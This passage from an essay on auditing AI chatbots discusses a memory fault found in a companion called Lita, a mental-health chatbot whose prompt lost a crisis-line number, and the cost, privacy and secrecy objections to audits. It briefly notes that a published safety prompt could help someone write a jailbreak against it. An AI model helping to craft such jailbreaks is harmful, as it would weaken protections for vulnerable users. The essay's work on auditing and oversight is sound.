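The weights had nothing to do with the fault, which barely showed in conversations. Users could ask for a list of what Lita had stored about them, but the list did not include what the software had discarded. The loss was worst for the most talkative user, for whom the software kept 12 of 61 observations, compared with 10 of 15 for the quietest. The researchers found the fault only about four months after drafting a description of Lita from its notes.

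This was a small study of one companion, and the companion's own builders did the audit. An outside auditor would need both the logs and the source code. The study also does not show how much the fault affected people's opinions, because the questionnaire was anonymous and the researchers could not match answers to logs.

Harbour could use records in a similar way. If each conversation's log included the prompt version, an investigator could compare how often the chatbot gave the crisis line's number before and after the deletion. Without the version, the investigator would see that the answers changed but would have to guess why.

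### Cost, privacy and secrecy

Cost is the most obvious objection. If Harbour changed its prompt every week and paid $300,000 for an audit each time, it would spend $15.6 million a year. Brundage and colleagues propose certificates that would avoid most of that cost by using automated tests for the frequent changes. They also want the depth of an audit to match the risk. They describe their cost estimates as very uncertain, and automation may not reduce the total if auditors spend the savings on more thorough tests.

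The logs of a mental-health chatbot contain some of the most private things people write, and requiring Harbour to keep them for auditors would create a new privacy risk. But much of the useful evidence is less sensitive. The researchers found Lita's fault by counting what the software had written, merged and discarded. Harbour could log the prompt's version, the model's name, the time and whether a classifier fired, without storing what the user wrote. Those records would show that the crisis line was no longer in the prompt, but not whether the chatbot's answers had become worse. To check the answers, an auditor could run both versions with simulated users, as Anthropic did in its own tests, or ask real users for permission to read their conversations.

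Companies also worry about trade secrets. Brundage and colleagues reply that businesses already show confidential material to accountants and possible buyers. Auditors could work on the company's premises or on monitored laptops, then publish a summary and give the full report to the board. Alternatively, auditors could run the tests inside protected hardware, as in *Attestable Audits*. Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute have tried this approach, but only on small systems not in commercial use. If a company refuses access without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to draw unfavourable conclusions.

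Neumann and Singh accept that publishing a safety prompt could also help someone write a jailbreak for it. Anthropic makes a similar argument for hiding its restriction on AI research. Neumann and Singh suggest disclosing such details selectively. For example, an auditor could read Harbour's full prompt and tell the public only whether it handles self-harm properly. The public would then have to trust the auditor, whom the audited company often chooses and pays. Brundage and colleagues warn that this arrangement has caused repeated problems in other industries, and want to see progress by the end of 2026 on other ways of paying auditors.
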